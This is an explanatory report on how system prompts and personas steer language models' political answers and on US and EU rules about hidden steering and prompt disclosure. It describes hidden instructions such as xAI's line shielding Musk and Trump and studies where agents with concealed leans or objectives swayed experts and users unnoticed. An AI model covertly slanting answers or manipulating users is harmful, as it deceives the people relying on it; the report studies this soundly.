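In a follow-up, the team wrote personas that combined an economic position with a position on government authority, such as left-wing and authoritarian. The personas didn't mention progress or tradition, but the models' scores on the progressive-to-traditional scale still varied by 32 to 62 points across personas. The authoritarian right-wing persona made every model socially traditional, while the other three left every model progressive.

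Six of the seven models also came closer to the requested position when it was left-libertarian or right-authoritarian than when it was left-authoritarian or right-libertarian. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed fairly close to their baselines under all four combined personas, whereas GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen reached all four requested quarters.

Debevc and colleagues found a similar limit. When they asked for a left-wing authoritarian, about 74% of their models' economic answers pointed left, but only 48% of their social answers pointed towards authority, slightly fewer than random guessing would give. (These averages leave out the smallest model.)

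The most likely reason is that certain political positions often appear together in the text a model learns from. People who demand strict order often defend tradition too, so a prompt asking for one can also produce the other. However, both experiments used quizzes, and a quiz can create such a link if its statements touch on two issues at once. If the link is real, a company that writes a narrow political instruction could shift answers on subjects it never considered.

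### A study that gave the credit to the model

Sakhawat and colleagues got almost the opposite result from the same kind of calculation. They gave seven models a 70-item quiz of the same type as Zagreb's, wording the request ten different ways and assigning no persona. On the quiz's economic scale, the model accounted for 98.1% of the variance and the wording for 0.4%. On the other scales they report, the model's share was at least 90%.

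The invented models from earlier show how both results can be true. Suppose that they now answer under three neutral wordings:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62.5 | 62 | 61.5 | 62 |
| Model B | 58.5 | 58 | 57.5 | 58 |
| Average | 60.5 | 60 | 59.5 | 60 |

The total variation is only 25, of which the models account for 24 and the wordings for 1. The average gap between the two models is still four points. That gap made up 0.6% of the variation when the prompts ranged from left to right, and it makes up 96% when they differ only in wording.

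A share of variance therefore depends on what else the researchers chose to vary. Bućan and colleagues accept that the prompts' large share is partly a result of writing personas to span the political spectrum. They argue that the models' small share is not, because a model that resisted the personas would have stood out. Such a model would indeed have increased the differences between models, but the tables show that widely spaced prompts also shrink the models' share automatically. The distances the models moved are better evidence than the percentages, and they are large however the variance is divided. On scales from 0 to 100, the models moved by an average of about 30 points across all 12 personas and by about 52 under the strongest right-wing one.

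### How the personas differ from a company's prompt

The Zagreb personas were 70 to 250 words long, and each was the model's entire system prompt apart from the instruction on how to answer. Gab's instructions to Arya come fairly close, since they also told the model what it believed. xAI's line about politically incorrect claims was very different because it was one sentence among many, named no position, and required evidence.

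Milder instructions also had less predictable effects. Bućan and colleagues checked whether the seven models changed their answers to the same statements. Under the strongest authoritarian persona they largely did, with an average correlation of 0.79, but under the mildest personas the correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the direction. A strongly worded prompt that works on one company's model would probably work on another's, but the effect of a mild prompt is harder to predict from one model to the next, and most known company prompts are mild.

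The forced choice may also exaggerate steerability, as Bućan and colleagues concede, because a model that would otherwise have qualified its answer at length has to pick one label. It is also unclear how well quiz scores predict a model's behavior on other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models judge the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and a model's quiz position didn't significantly predict its mistakes. Debevc and colleagues found that political personas had only modest effects on how models identified hate speech, compared with the effects of model size and the group under attack.

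### One-word labels and worked examples

Short instructions can have little effect on a model's political answers. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. Each system prompt was a single sentence, such as an instruction to answer "based on a left ideology", or the same instruction with "right" in place of "left". They compared the answers under the two labels.

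Most of the models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed. The clear exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and a small version of Gemma 2. The results were much the same when the team then added a position on each of nine subjects, including immigration, gun control and the death penalty.

Examples in the user's message worked better. Before each question, the team showed the model four other political questions with answers that fitted one ideology, rewording some so that "yes" wasn't always the left-wing answer. The models' answers shifted substantially, mostly on economic questions, and the shift grew as the team increased the number of examples from one to nine.

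But when the team reversed the test questions, so that "yes" meant less freedom, most models shifted even more, and in the opposite direction from the one expected. Only Gemma and the GPT-5 models still answered in line with their assigned ideology. The team suspects that some models' training data included similar questions. Whatever the cause, a shift that changes direction with the form of the question is poor evidence that a model has adopted an ideology.

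### Two hundred thousand personas

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, got much larger effects from labels. They asked seven downloadable models to answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a historian from Ankara or a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Then they added either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and repeated the test. The following shifts are for four of the models, on scales from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian):

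| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |

The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models as intended. The left-libertarian label usually had a smaller effect, at least partly because the models' answers were already left-libertarian by default. It also moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. Americans often associate "libertarian" with free markets, and that association may have outweighed the word "left".

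Both experiments included Llama 3.1 8B. It didn't respond clearly to "left" and "right" in Bianchi's, but its answers moved by about four points here. The reason is uncertain because the two teams used different labels, questions and answer formats, and Bianchi and colleagues ran a compressed copy of the model. "Right" is also vaguer than "right-authoritarian". A religious conservative and a free-market libertarian would both accept "right" but disagree about many questions of personal freedom.

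The invented personas affected the answers even without a label. Those connected with business moved the models to the right on economics, and those connected with history moved them to the left. Occupation may not be the whole cause, since some of the descriptions mentioned politics openly. Still, similar associations may help explain the small shifts that memory produced in ChatGPT's answers.

### Arguments instead of roles

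In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would change their own answers, rather than answers given while playing a role. They collected 3,117 answers from nine models on 24 issues, including Kashmir, Crimea and the rights of women. They first asked each question directly, in three wordings, and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Then they tried four ways to change it: a brief argument for the other side, brief arguments for both sides, a reversed question, and translation into a language spoken in the countries concerned.

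In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of the attempts changed the model's stance. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on the fewest issues, five, while the small model Mistral-7B changed on 19. The opposing argument changed Grok's stance on just one issue, but it did change GPT-5's answer on whether a desire for democracy had caused the Arab Spring. GPT-5 first answered yes, then no after a short counterargument.

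Translation had the largest effect on the seven models that could answer in other languages. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when answering in Greek and with Turkey when answering in Turkish. DeepSeek's answers on Tibet and the South China Sea stayed pro-government throughout.

These tests changed only the user's message, so the results don't show that Grok would resist its own system prompt. Another version of Grok readily shifted its political answers in the Zagreb experiment. A model can hold its position against a one-sentence argument and still take the opposite one when a persona prompt requires it. This would suit a company that wanted to steer its chatbot, since the company could change the model's stance with a paragraph, while users would have trouble arguing the model out of it.

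### Small edits and free-form answers

The test closest to a real prompt edit used an instruction that doesn't mention politics, a 30-word limit on answers. In the *Washington Post*'s test, OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers under a system prompt with that limit. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of the test with GPT-5.5. The writer got similar results with the *Post*'s prompt, which weakens OpenAI's statement that it couldn't replicate them. The share of purely left-leaning answers fell to 62% when the writer removed the word limit, and to 34% with no system prompt at all.

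A rule about length therefore accounted for a difference of about 18 percentage points. This is probably because a model with room for only one argument gives the most likely one, but adds the other side when it has more space. Removing the rest of the prompt, including the instruction to write for ninth-graders, made a further difference of 28 points, but it is unclear which part was responsible. An auditor who searched a company's prompt for political words would miss all of these lines.

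In the experiment with 10,007 Americans, Hall and colleagues found that instructions to be neutral also affect free-form answers. People, particularly Republicans, perceived less of a left lean in answers given with these instructions, according to Polarization Research Lab. Neutrality is also achievable in principle. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* covered 20 controversial issues and found that on every one, an answer could win high approval from people on both sides.

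A single prompt can just as easily make answers less neutral. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models summarise transcripts and used another model to score the summaries for neutrality from 1 to 5. One biased prompt lowered the average from 4.24 to 2.14, even though the models had the full transcript. Larger models wrote more polished summaries that were still slanted.

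The effect of a neutrality instruction is less clear. Debevc and colleagues told their models to answer a multiple-choice test as centrists. The share of economic statements for which the largest Gemma model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%. But the share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%, and the share of its social answers that pointed in the libertarian direction barely changed, from 70% to 71%. The instruction mostly made the model's answers milder. If the same happens in free-form answers, a chatbot could seem much more neutral to readers while still favouring the same side on most questions.

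## Government rules on hidden political steering

A company can substantially change a model's political answers with a paragraph of instructions that users never see, and no US federal statute forbids this outright. Since July 2025 the federal government has set political conditions on the language models it buys. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering as deception. Both approaches let a company do some steering if it is open about it, but they require very different kinds of disclosure.

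### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

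Under the neutrality principle, developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model can therefore write a conservative speech if a user asks for one. A developer can also build in its own judgment, as long as users can easily find out about it.

The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. Most models lean left by default, but a developer who never chose that lean hasn't broken the rule. In February 2025, xAI's system prompt for Grok included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. That instruction probably would have broken the rule, because someone wrote the judgment into the prompt and users learned of it only by extracting the prompt.

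The order is less clear about openly partisan models. A vendor that published a partisan prompt would satisfy the rule for developers, but an agency could still object that the model wasn't a neutral tool, because the exception for accessible judgments doesn't apply to the neutrality requirement.

The order also describes the problem from one side. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism" and unconscious bias among the ideas that distort AI, and its three examples of bad behaviour are all progressive excesses. In one, a model, apparently Google's Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The order has no example comparable to Grok's praise of Hitler, which came 15 days before Trump signed it. Its rule for developers is still general enough to cover partisan judgments of any kind.

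If a vendor breaks these principles and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The order does not cover chatbots sold to the public, and it includes a warning that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

### What agencies must request and what they may request

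The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued them on 11 December as memo M-26-04. Whenever an agency invites bids for a language model, it must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
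- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
- tutorials, guides or similar resources for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles, for which an ordinary email inbox is enough.

System prompts appear instead on a second, optional list, for agencies that decide they need more information about a particular use. Vought suggests asking for the instructions that govern how a model responds when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. An agency may also ask about content filters, the results of political bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with the rules of governments other than the US federal government. He notes that agencies may need this extra documentation for chatbots that serve the public.

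A purchasing officer could therefore follow the memo exactly without ever seeing the system prompt. A use policy and a model card would probably not reveal a line like xAI's about Musk and Trump. The feedback channel might eventually help, but only if users notice the slant and report it.

Agencies often buy models through resellers, who may not have the developer's system prompt. Vought acknowledges that the information available then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. He allows agencies to ask resellers about any system prompts, filters or further training the resellers have added.

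Even when an agency obtains a system prompt, the memo requires neither the agency nor the vendor to publish it. But the order's test is whether a judgment is accessible to the *user*. The purchasing office may know exactly how the vendor has instructed its chatbot while the federal employee using it has no idea. A journalist could file a freedom of information request, but the vendor could argue that the prompt is confidential business information.

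The memo excludes national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. It also doesn't bind agencies that use models under free open-source licences. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo expires on 11 December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless the budget director decides otherwise. The current administration will make that decision, because Trump's term runs until January 2029.

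### How the Energy Department wrote it into contracts

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May, shows in detail how one agency has applied the memo. It requires the department's contracting officers to add a standard clause to new contracts in which AI is a main part of the purchase, and to existing contracts where practicable.

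The clause is stricter than the order. It requires that a contractor's system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour, though users can still request a particular perspective. It has no exception for judgments that the developer has disclosed, and it doesn't require the slant to be intentional. Under a literal reading, a model that leans left because of its training data would breach the clause, and so would one with a partisan prompt that the vendor has published. Many models lean left in tests, so few vendors could be confident of complying.

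The department can require contractors to test for bias, including with paired requests from opposing political sides, and to supply summaries of the results. Contractors must recheck compliance every year. They must describe the system prompts and safety policies that "materially affect model behavior", but only if the government asks. If a contractor fails to correct a breach, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the AI's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

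A contractor must give advance written notice of material changes to a model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation if they are likely to affect neutrality, but this list doesn't name system prompts. A contractor might argue that a new line about which sources to trust was none of these things, although it could change political answers the same day. xAI edited Grok's prompt three times in one week of July 2025, so an agency that read the prompt only when it signed the contract could soon have an outdated copy.

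The clause also doesn't apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. The department says it needs more time to work out how the policy should apply to research, so for now the clause doesn't cover a large part of what it pays for.

### The FTC's argument, step by step

The FTC's proposal concerns chatbots sold to everyone. It also came from a Trump order, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which required the FTC to explain how its powers apply when state laws require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The agency released the proposal on 1 July 2026 after a 2–0 vote and invited comments until 31 July (FTC, 2026).

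The argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) gives a full account of how the FTC applies this test to chatbots:

1. **Companies advertise accuracy.** The FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and similar language from OpenAI.
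2. **Consumers rely on it.** People ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships. The FTC cites a figure, which it took from a magazine column, that more than 90% of users don't check the answers any further.
3. **The company steers the model towards something else without telling them.** The example is a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts.
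4. **The product no longer matches the promise.** Consumers think they are getting the model's best attempt at an accurate answer, and they aren't. That may be deceptive.

The FTC does not treat ordinary errors as deception. When a model invents a court case because of its technical limits, nobody chose that result. The company's motive doesn't matter, so a developer that steered its model to avoid bad publicity would face the same legal risk as one that did it for a cause. Sayyed (2026), in *Sayyed Comments FTC AI Policy Statement*, filed by the think tank TechFreedom, accepts that this part is well-settled law.

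The second step is the weakest. People who don't check an answer may trust it, or they may not care enough to check. Neither shows what they believe about the developer's political aims, and the FTC cites no survey of those beliefs. The experiment with 10,007 Americans suggests that people can recognise a slant when they compare several answers, but chatbot users normally see only one.

The proposal is also a departure for the agency. Its earlier AI cases mostly concerned claims about what a product could do, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out. In one, DoNotPay had advertised its chatbot as able to replace a lawyer. Investigators can test such a claim by giving the chatbot legal work. To test whether a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy, investigators need to know what an accurate answer would have been and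 what the company was trying to achieve.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still listed as a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at the end of August. It is unclear whether the agency has adopted it since. A final version would explain how the FTC reads an existing law but would not create new legal duties. The agency would still have to persuade a court to accept its reading in an actual case.

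### Disclosure and state laws

A company can avoid the charge of deception by making clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect", according to a summary of the proposal, the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), a disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change the expectations created by the company's marketing. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and a notice that appears only once probably isn't either. The more surprising the steering, the more visible the notice has to be. For example, a company that advertised its chatbot as "truth-seeking" but quietly favoured its owner would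 need to explain much more than one that advertised a "conservative chatbot".

Companies could also respond by promising less. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, advises companies to consider whether their public statements about accuracy match what they optimise their models to do. A company could fix a mismatch and reduce its legal risk by removing the hidden instruction, which would change the chatbot's answers. It could also do so by deleting "accurate" from its website and leaving the answers as they are.

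The FTC applies the same reasoning to state laws, and singles out Colorado's. It is concerned that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could lead developers to distort accurate outputs to make results more even across groups. If a developer did this without telling users, complying with state law would be no defence. The FTC adds that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, even though the FTC Act doesn't expressly say so.

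The Colorado law has little to do with political answers. From January 2027 it will cover automated systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and the like, and it excludes systems that their makers didn't intend for such uses. It won't cover a chatbot's opinion of the electoral college. PPC Land reports that xAI sued Colorado over an earlier version in April 2026, that the Justice Department joined the suit, and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. No court has yet decided whether Section 5 overrides a law like this one.

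### Is there an unsteered model to compare with?

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaign on digital rights, want the FTC to withdraw the statement altogether. Their joint submission, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), is the fullest objection to the proposal.

They argue first that the FTC has misunderstood how developers make these models. A model is hardly usable as a chatbot before post-training, and every choice in post-training involves somebody's values, so there is no neutral version underneath. A single statement can be accurate, but the groups think it makes no more sense to call a whole language model "accurate" than to call a search engine's ranking accurate. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from another law firm, ZwillGen, makes a similar criticism.

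This argument is convincing about post-training but much less so about system prompts. A model run without a given line in its prompt still has values, but it is a good baseline for measuring that line's effect. Nobody needs a theory of neutral AI to see that telling Grok to ignore sources that criticise its owner will change how it describes its owner.

The FTC's example of "historical injustices" concerns training, where the objection is strongest. A developer who corrects a skewed collection of old texts may be making the model more accurate, and an outsider would have trouble telling that correction from an ideological one. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line defining bias "may be difficult to draw".

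### Free speech and the limits of deception law

The three groups also argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display as protected expression. The groups think a developer's choices about training and instructions deserve the same protection. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, so a paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent warning, a rule they say few Americans would call consumer protection.

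Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, reach much the same conclusion from a free-market position. They compare chatbots to video games, which can promote political values without a label on the box. They argue that to enforce its policy, the FTC would have to decide whether a company's stated ideology matched its code and its model's answers. They think users can rely instead on independent tests, such as the *Washington Post*'s. Unlike the three groups, they share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws and want Congress to replace them with a national framework.

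The comparison with games has a weakness. Players can see a game's story, and reviewers can describe it before people buy the game, but chatbot users can't see an instruction to leave out certain sources. The *Post*'s test could not have found such an instruction because it replaced the companies' prompts with its own.

The three groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company describes its product one way and secretly builds it to behave in another. The FTC says it is only applying that law. They disagree about how specific the company's promise has to be. "Accurate" and "truth-seeking" are vague, and a court might treat them as boasts that no reasonable customer takes literally. OpenAI's pledge never to deliberately compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products is much more definite. If a genuine leak showed that OpenAI had broken it, the FTC could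 probably bring an ordinary deception case without a new policy.

The required disclosure raises another constitutional question. US courts give the government more freedom to make a business publish "purely factual and uncontroversial information" than to make it state a belief. The three groups argue that the FTC would be forcing companies to admit they had put ideology ahead of accuracy, a contested description that many would sincerely reject. They think a law requiring companies to release their system prompts would have a better chance in court. The text already exists, and a company could publish it without characterising it.

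### Authority and political pressure

The three groups rely on a close precedent for the limits of the FTC's legal powers. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission issued a policy statement setting out principles for an open internet. When it later tried to enforce them against the cable company Comcast, a federal appeals court threw out its order in 2010 because policy statements aren't "delegations of regulatory authority". The groups conclude that an FTC policy statement can't override Colorado's law. They add that Trump's December order separately asks for legislation to do that, which suggests that its drafters knew a statement wouldn't be enough.

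A statement with no legal force can still change what companies do, because an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. A developer may prefer to adjust its model to suit the administration. The groups call this "jawboning", meaning the use of official pressure to obtain what the government couldn't lawfully order. Companies have to be more cautious when the standard is vague. Purnell and Thierer expect future administrations to use the same power against their own opponents. For instance, a Democratic FTC could decide that a chatbot's doubts about climate science were a "suppression of accuracy".

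The three groups already see signs of favouritism. They know of no FTC action against xAI over the "MechaHitler" posts, the replies about "white genocide" or Grok's later unrealistic praise of Musk. The Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million shortly after the "MechaHitler" posts. In February 2026, by contrast, Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology.

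The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. The defence contract came before the "woke AI" order, and the immediate cause of the quarrel with Anthropic was the company's terms for military use. The Hitler posts probably resulted from an error, so they would make a weak deception case. xAI's instruction protecting Musk and Trump is a better test than any of the groups' examples. It was deliberate, xAI's users didn't know about it, and it benefited the owner of a product advertised as truth-seeking. If the FTC adopts its policy and then pursues only cases of progressive steering, the charge of favouritism will be hard to rebut.

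### Would a prompt on GitHub be enough?

On 6 July 2025, xAI published a prompt on GitHub that told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, with no need to repeat this to the user. Suppose a company did the same today with a chatbot it sold to both the government and the public.

Under Trump's order, the company would have a good argument that the judgment was "readily accessible", because anyone can open the file for free and the order lists the system prompt among the things a vendor can disclose to comply. An agency could reply that "readily" means more than "possible to find", since most people who use a chatbot have never visited GitHub and nothing in the conversation would direct them there. Neither the order nor the memo defines the phrase. The company would probably prevail, since the order calls for the budget office to give vendors latitude, but only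 if the file matched the production prompt. The old instructions that Grok received by accident on 7 July weren't in the published files, so xAI couldn't have used GitHub to show that it had disclosed them.

The same file would almost certainly fail the FTC's test. If a sentence in the terms of service is too obscure, a file on a programmers' website is even more so. Readers would also have to work out how the instruction might slant an answer, when the FTC wants the company to make such priorities clear. The words about not repeating the instruction would also keep the disclosure out of the one place where users would see it.

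A short notice beside the chat window, with a link to the full prompt, would come much closer. But the company could also deny that it had anything to disclose, arguing that discounting biased opinion makes answers more accurate, which is what its customers expect. The FTC would then have to decide whether the press is biased, and the critics' warning about a government arbiter of truth would look well founded.

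Applied to three cases from the record, the rules would probably give these results:

| Case | Order's rule for developers | Energy Department's clause | FTC's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished line shielding Musk and Trump | Breach | Breach | Deceptive |
| Media-bias line, published on GitHub | Allowed | Breach if default answers favour a side | Disclosure too obscure |
| Left lean that the developer never intended | Allowed | Possible breach | Not covered |

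### Disclosure duties in the European Union

European law comes closer to requiring companies to disclose system prompts, but again only to officials. The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including an account of what they designed the model to optimise for. They must give it to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request. The Act doesn't list system prompts in what the documentation must contain.

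A voluntary code of practice accompanies the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. The report has to cover the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. xAI signed that chapter in 2025 and declined the others. The chapter is meant to help officials assess large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the AI Office doesn't have to check the prompt for political slant. Neither the Act nor the code gives Grok users in the EU a right to see its system prompt.

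## What companies should disclose about their prompts

American and European rules let some officials ask for system prompts but give users no right to see them, so companies mostly decide what the public learns. That would matter less if people could notice a hidden slant and allow for it, but in two experiments published in autumn 2026, hidden instructions swayed people, most of whom noticed nothing wrong.

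### Following a lean without knowing it

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether experts make the important decisions when they work with an AI agent, or defer to it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper, had 50 professional analysts use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for farmers. The analysts then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. The farming cooperative and its data were invented. On the way to a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

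- whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating cost;
- whether to compare the farms' changes over time or their adjusted levels;
- whether to cover all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes a study of cases in which a competent analyst could defend either of two options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the researchers put that lean in a system prompt the analyst couldn't see. They also told the agent to be honest, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the evidence clearly supported the other option.

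The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. The researchers' main measure was

effect of the lean = P(A | agent favours A) − P(A | agent favours B)

where P(A) is the share of analysts who chose option A. An agent with no influence would score zero. The result was 72 percentage points.

The lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence, but it suggests that an instruction can influence a conclusion without mentioning it, much as a line about sources can change a chatbot's political answer.

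Nobody suspected that the agent had been assigned a lean. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner points out that asking people how much they relied on AI therefore gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

The task wasn't political, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. By contrast, many people already have firm opinions on abortion or taxes, which may make them harder to persuade. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suggests that a hidden bias has more influence when the task matters less to people and when the bias matches their own. One result is some evidence against this hypothesis, since analysts who had already taken a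 side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

In the other experiment, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Some of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote an option that was worse for the user, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times. Yet in the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called the adviser with only the hidden objective helpful, and 79% said the same of one that also used established influence tactics.

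### How far chatbots can move political opinions

Political opinions can shift too, at least briefly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments about a $15 minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, with 19,145 participants. The researchers instructed chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to argue for one side, and measured opinions immediately afterwards.

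In the first experiment, the chatbots increased support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points compared with a placebo. A campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds increased it by 13.5 points. The median chatbot conversation included more than 600 words from the model, so some of the chatbots' advantage may have come from taking up more of people's time.

In the second experiment, the chatbots argued against each person's existing view:

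| Model | Average effect, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

The effects were larger when the chatbots argued for the Democratic position. Chen and colleagues can't say whether this was because of the models, the participants or the choice of issues. The models almost always followed the instruction to persuade, but in one conversation Claude declined and discussed both sides instead.

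These chatbots argued openly for a position, whereas most known company prompts are much milder, and the effects may have faded within days. The figures are therefore closer to an upper estimate of the effect a political instruction could have in one conversation. But people return to a chatbot many times, and a subtle slant gives them less reason to argue back.

None of these experiments compared people who knew about the hidden instruction with people who didn't, so they show that people can miss a chatbot's political lean, but not that a notice would protect them from it. Disclosure would still be useful if a notice didn't protect users, because journalists, researchers and competitors can object to a bad instruction even if most users never read it.

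### What users say they want

The best evidence on what users want comes from a study that Neumann and colleagues presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. They collected 1,309 system prompts from company releases and popular online collections, and sorted the instructions into seven topics, including the chatbot's role, style and values. Most of the prompts were for single-purpose custom chatbots, such as one that teaches German to beginners. The researchers then showed examples to 109 English-speaking users and asked what they thought.

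Only 12% of participants had been completely unaware that system prompts exist. When participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks, they gave biased worldviews the most, 16.4 on average. One participant said they would be "very curious to know if ideological shaping was occurring" in conversations about subjects like politics.

Of the 109 users, 68% definitely wanted some transparency and another 21% wanted it in certain situations. They disagreed about the form. The most popular choice, the full text, received only 27%, and a summary received 23%. About 60% wanted the information when they first used a product, and 55% when the company updated the prompt.

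People who have just read about hidden instructions may express more interest in them than they would in ordinary use. Still, about 73% of the participants accepted security as a valid argument against publication, and 40% accepted the argument that somebody might use the text as a political weapon.

Neumann and colleagues recommend disclosing prompts in layers. Users would see a short "prompt card" explaining what the instructions do, why the company wrote them and whom they affect, and could read the full text in the settings. The company would keep an internal record of every change, test prompts for bias throughout their life cycle, and assess the likely effects of major edits. Outside auditors would check its work, and people harmed by a bad prompt would have a way to seek redress.

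### The full text

A published prompt lets outsiders compare a company's instructions with its promises. Lasser thinks inspecting system prompts may soon be the most revealing thing a compliance officer can do, because a company that advertises its values would have to decide whether to put them in its instructions. To look for political steering, outsiders could check whether a chatbot advertised as "truth-seeking" has an instruction that protects the company's owner.

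Few ordinary users will make that comparison. The Anthropic prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected in July 2025 averaged about 11,700 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, and xAI's averaged 3,200 characters. The full text is mainly useful to specialists, who can then explain it to everyone else. To be useful to them, it has to include the instructions for web search and other tools, and any text the company inserts ahead of API requests.

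Readers can't tell from a prompt's wording how strongly a model will respond to it. Chen and colleagues gave half of their chatbots an extra instruction to persuade people with information. GPT-5's average persuasive effect was 11.0 points with that instruction and 20.4 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 20.3 with it and 17.4 without, a difference well within the margin of error. Someone who read the instruction would probably have expected it to make both models more persuasive.

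### A dated record of changes

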